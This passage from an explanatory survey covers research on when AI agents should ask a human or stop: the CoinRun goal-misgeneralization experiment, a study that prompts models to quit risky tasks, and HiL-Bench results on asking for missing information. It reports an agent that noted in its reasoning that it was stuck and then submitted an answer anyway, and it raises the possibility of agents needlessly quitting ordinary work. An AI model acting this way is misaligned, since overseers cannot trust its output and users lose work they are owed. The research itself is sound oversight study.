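Simulated runs that always start from the beginning are also useless for some classes of VC dimension 1 if no policy fits all the physician's answers. With a simulator that can continue from what has actually happened, as a language model continues a text, the number of extra mistakes is at most of the order of √(dT(1 + K)). The computation is fast if the agent has a subroutine that finds the best-fitting policy. But a simulator that is off by a tenth of a bit per patient has K = 100,000 after a million patients, and the bound then allows more than 300,000 extra mistakes even for d = 1.

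The theorem does not by itself make an agent safe. The agent sees the physician's answer every time, so it never becomes less dependent on her, and its doses cannot affect which patients come next. The reductions described earlier might supply the missing parts, but that would need a new proof.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

The safety theorems rely on the agent to recognize unfamiliar cases. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a trained network can do this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin.

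During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The agent could ask for help from a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. Another group used Deep-SVDD, a detector that learns what ordinary inputs look like and scores new inputs by how far they are from the ordinary ones.

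Over 1,000 game levels, no method beat asking at random moments. The methods based on uncertainty were clearly worse than random, because the agent mostly became unsure at the wall, after it had passed the coin.

The experimenters also trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the detectors, so a good rule for asking did exist. The program given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal features asked less often with the coin in view than without it, and seemed to ask near ledges instead. The experimenters concluded that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all, since the agent could win during training by running right.

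"Ask when you see the coin" is simple to state in terms of what is on the screen, but it can't be stated in terms of the agent's learned features. A learned representation can therefore make the overseer's judgement simpler, or it can leave out information the judgement depends on, as the patients' records left out the second drug. Language models probably discard less information because they learn from much broader data than this agent did, but the experiment does not test that.

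### Telling agents when to quit

With language models, designers can also tell the model in words when to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with unclear instructions and potentially serious consequences. In one, the user wants to move all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two.

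Telling the models that they were allowed to quit raised their safety by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. A longer instruction listed conditions under which they must quit, such as when they could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. This instruction raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03 on a similar scale.

The effect varied widely across models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. The average across all 12 models rose from about 0.78 to 1.18, which is still close to 1, a score that means mild harm is likely or severe harm is possible. Another language model simulated the tools and graded the results. Every task was risky by design, so the study does not show how often the agents would needlessly quit ordinary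 work.

A few sentences were enough to change behaviour because the models already had some grasp of what "negative consequences" are. This fits the idea that a rule for when to stop can be short if the model already has the right concepts. It provides little evidence about the complexity of any overseer's own rule, because the agents never had to predict one.

### Knowing when to ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tests whether agents ask for information they lack. It has 300 programming and database tasks, from which annotators removed or obscured 1,131 pieces of necessary information. For example, an agent might have to find the number of "quick pit stops" in a database without being told what counts as quick. The agent can ask a simulated human, who answers only questions about a missing piece. The table shows results on the database tasks,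 with three attempts allowed per task.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, the models solved 67% to 85% when given all the information and 1% to 9% when they had to ask for what was missing. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, whereas Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. These were leading models in early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

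The annotators chose gaps that no agent could fill by searching or guessing. The answers are therefore as arbitrary as the coin flips in the impossibility theorem, and learning them for one task would not help with the next. But an agent can learn to recognize that information is missing, which is the kind of simple rule for when to ask that worked for the drug pairs.

A training experiment suggests that this rule is learnable. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalized it for irrelevant ones. After training on only 120 tasks, it asked better questions and solved more of the held-out tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks, and vice versa. Such transfer from so few examples would be surprising if the rule were complicated in the model's own features. However, the test used only 30 tasks of each kind,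 and annotators had planted every gap, so it can't show how often the model would miss a rare, unplanned one.
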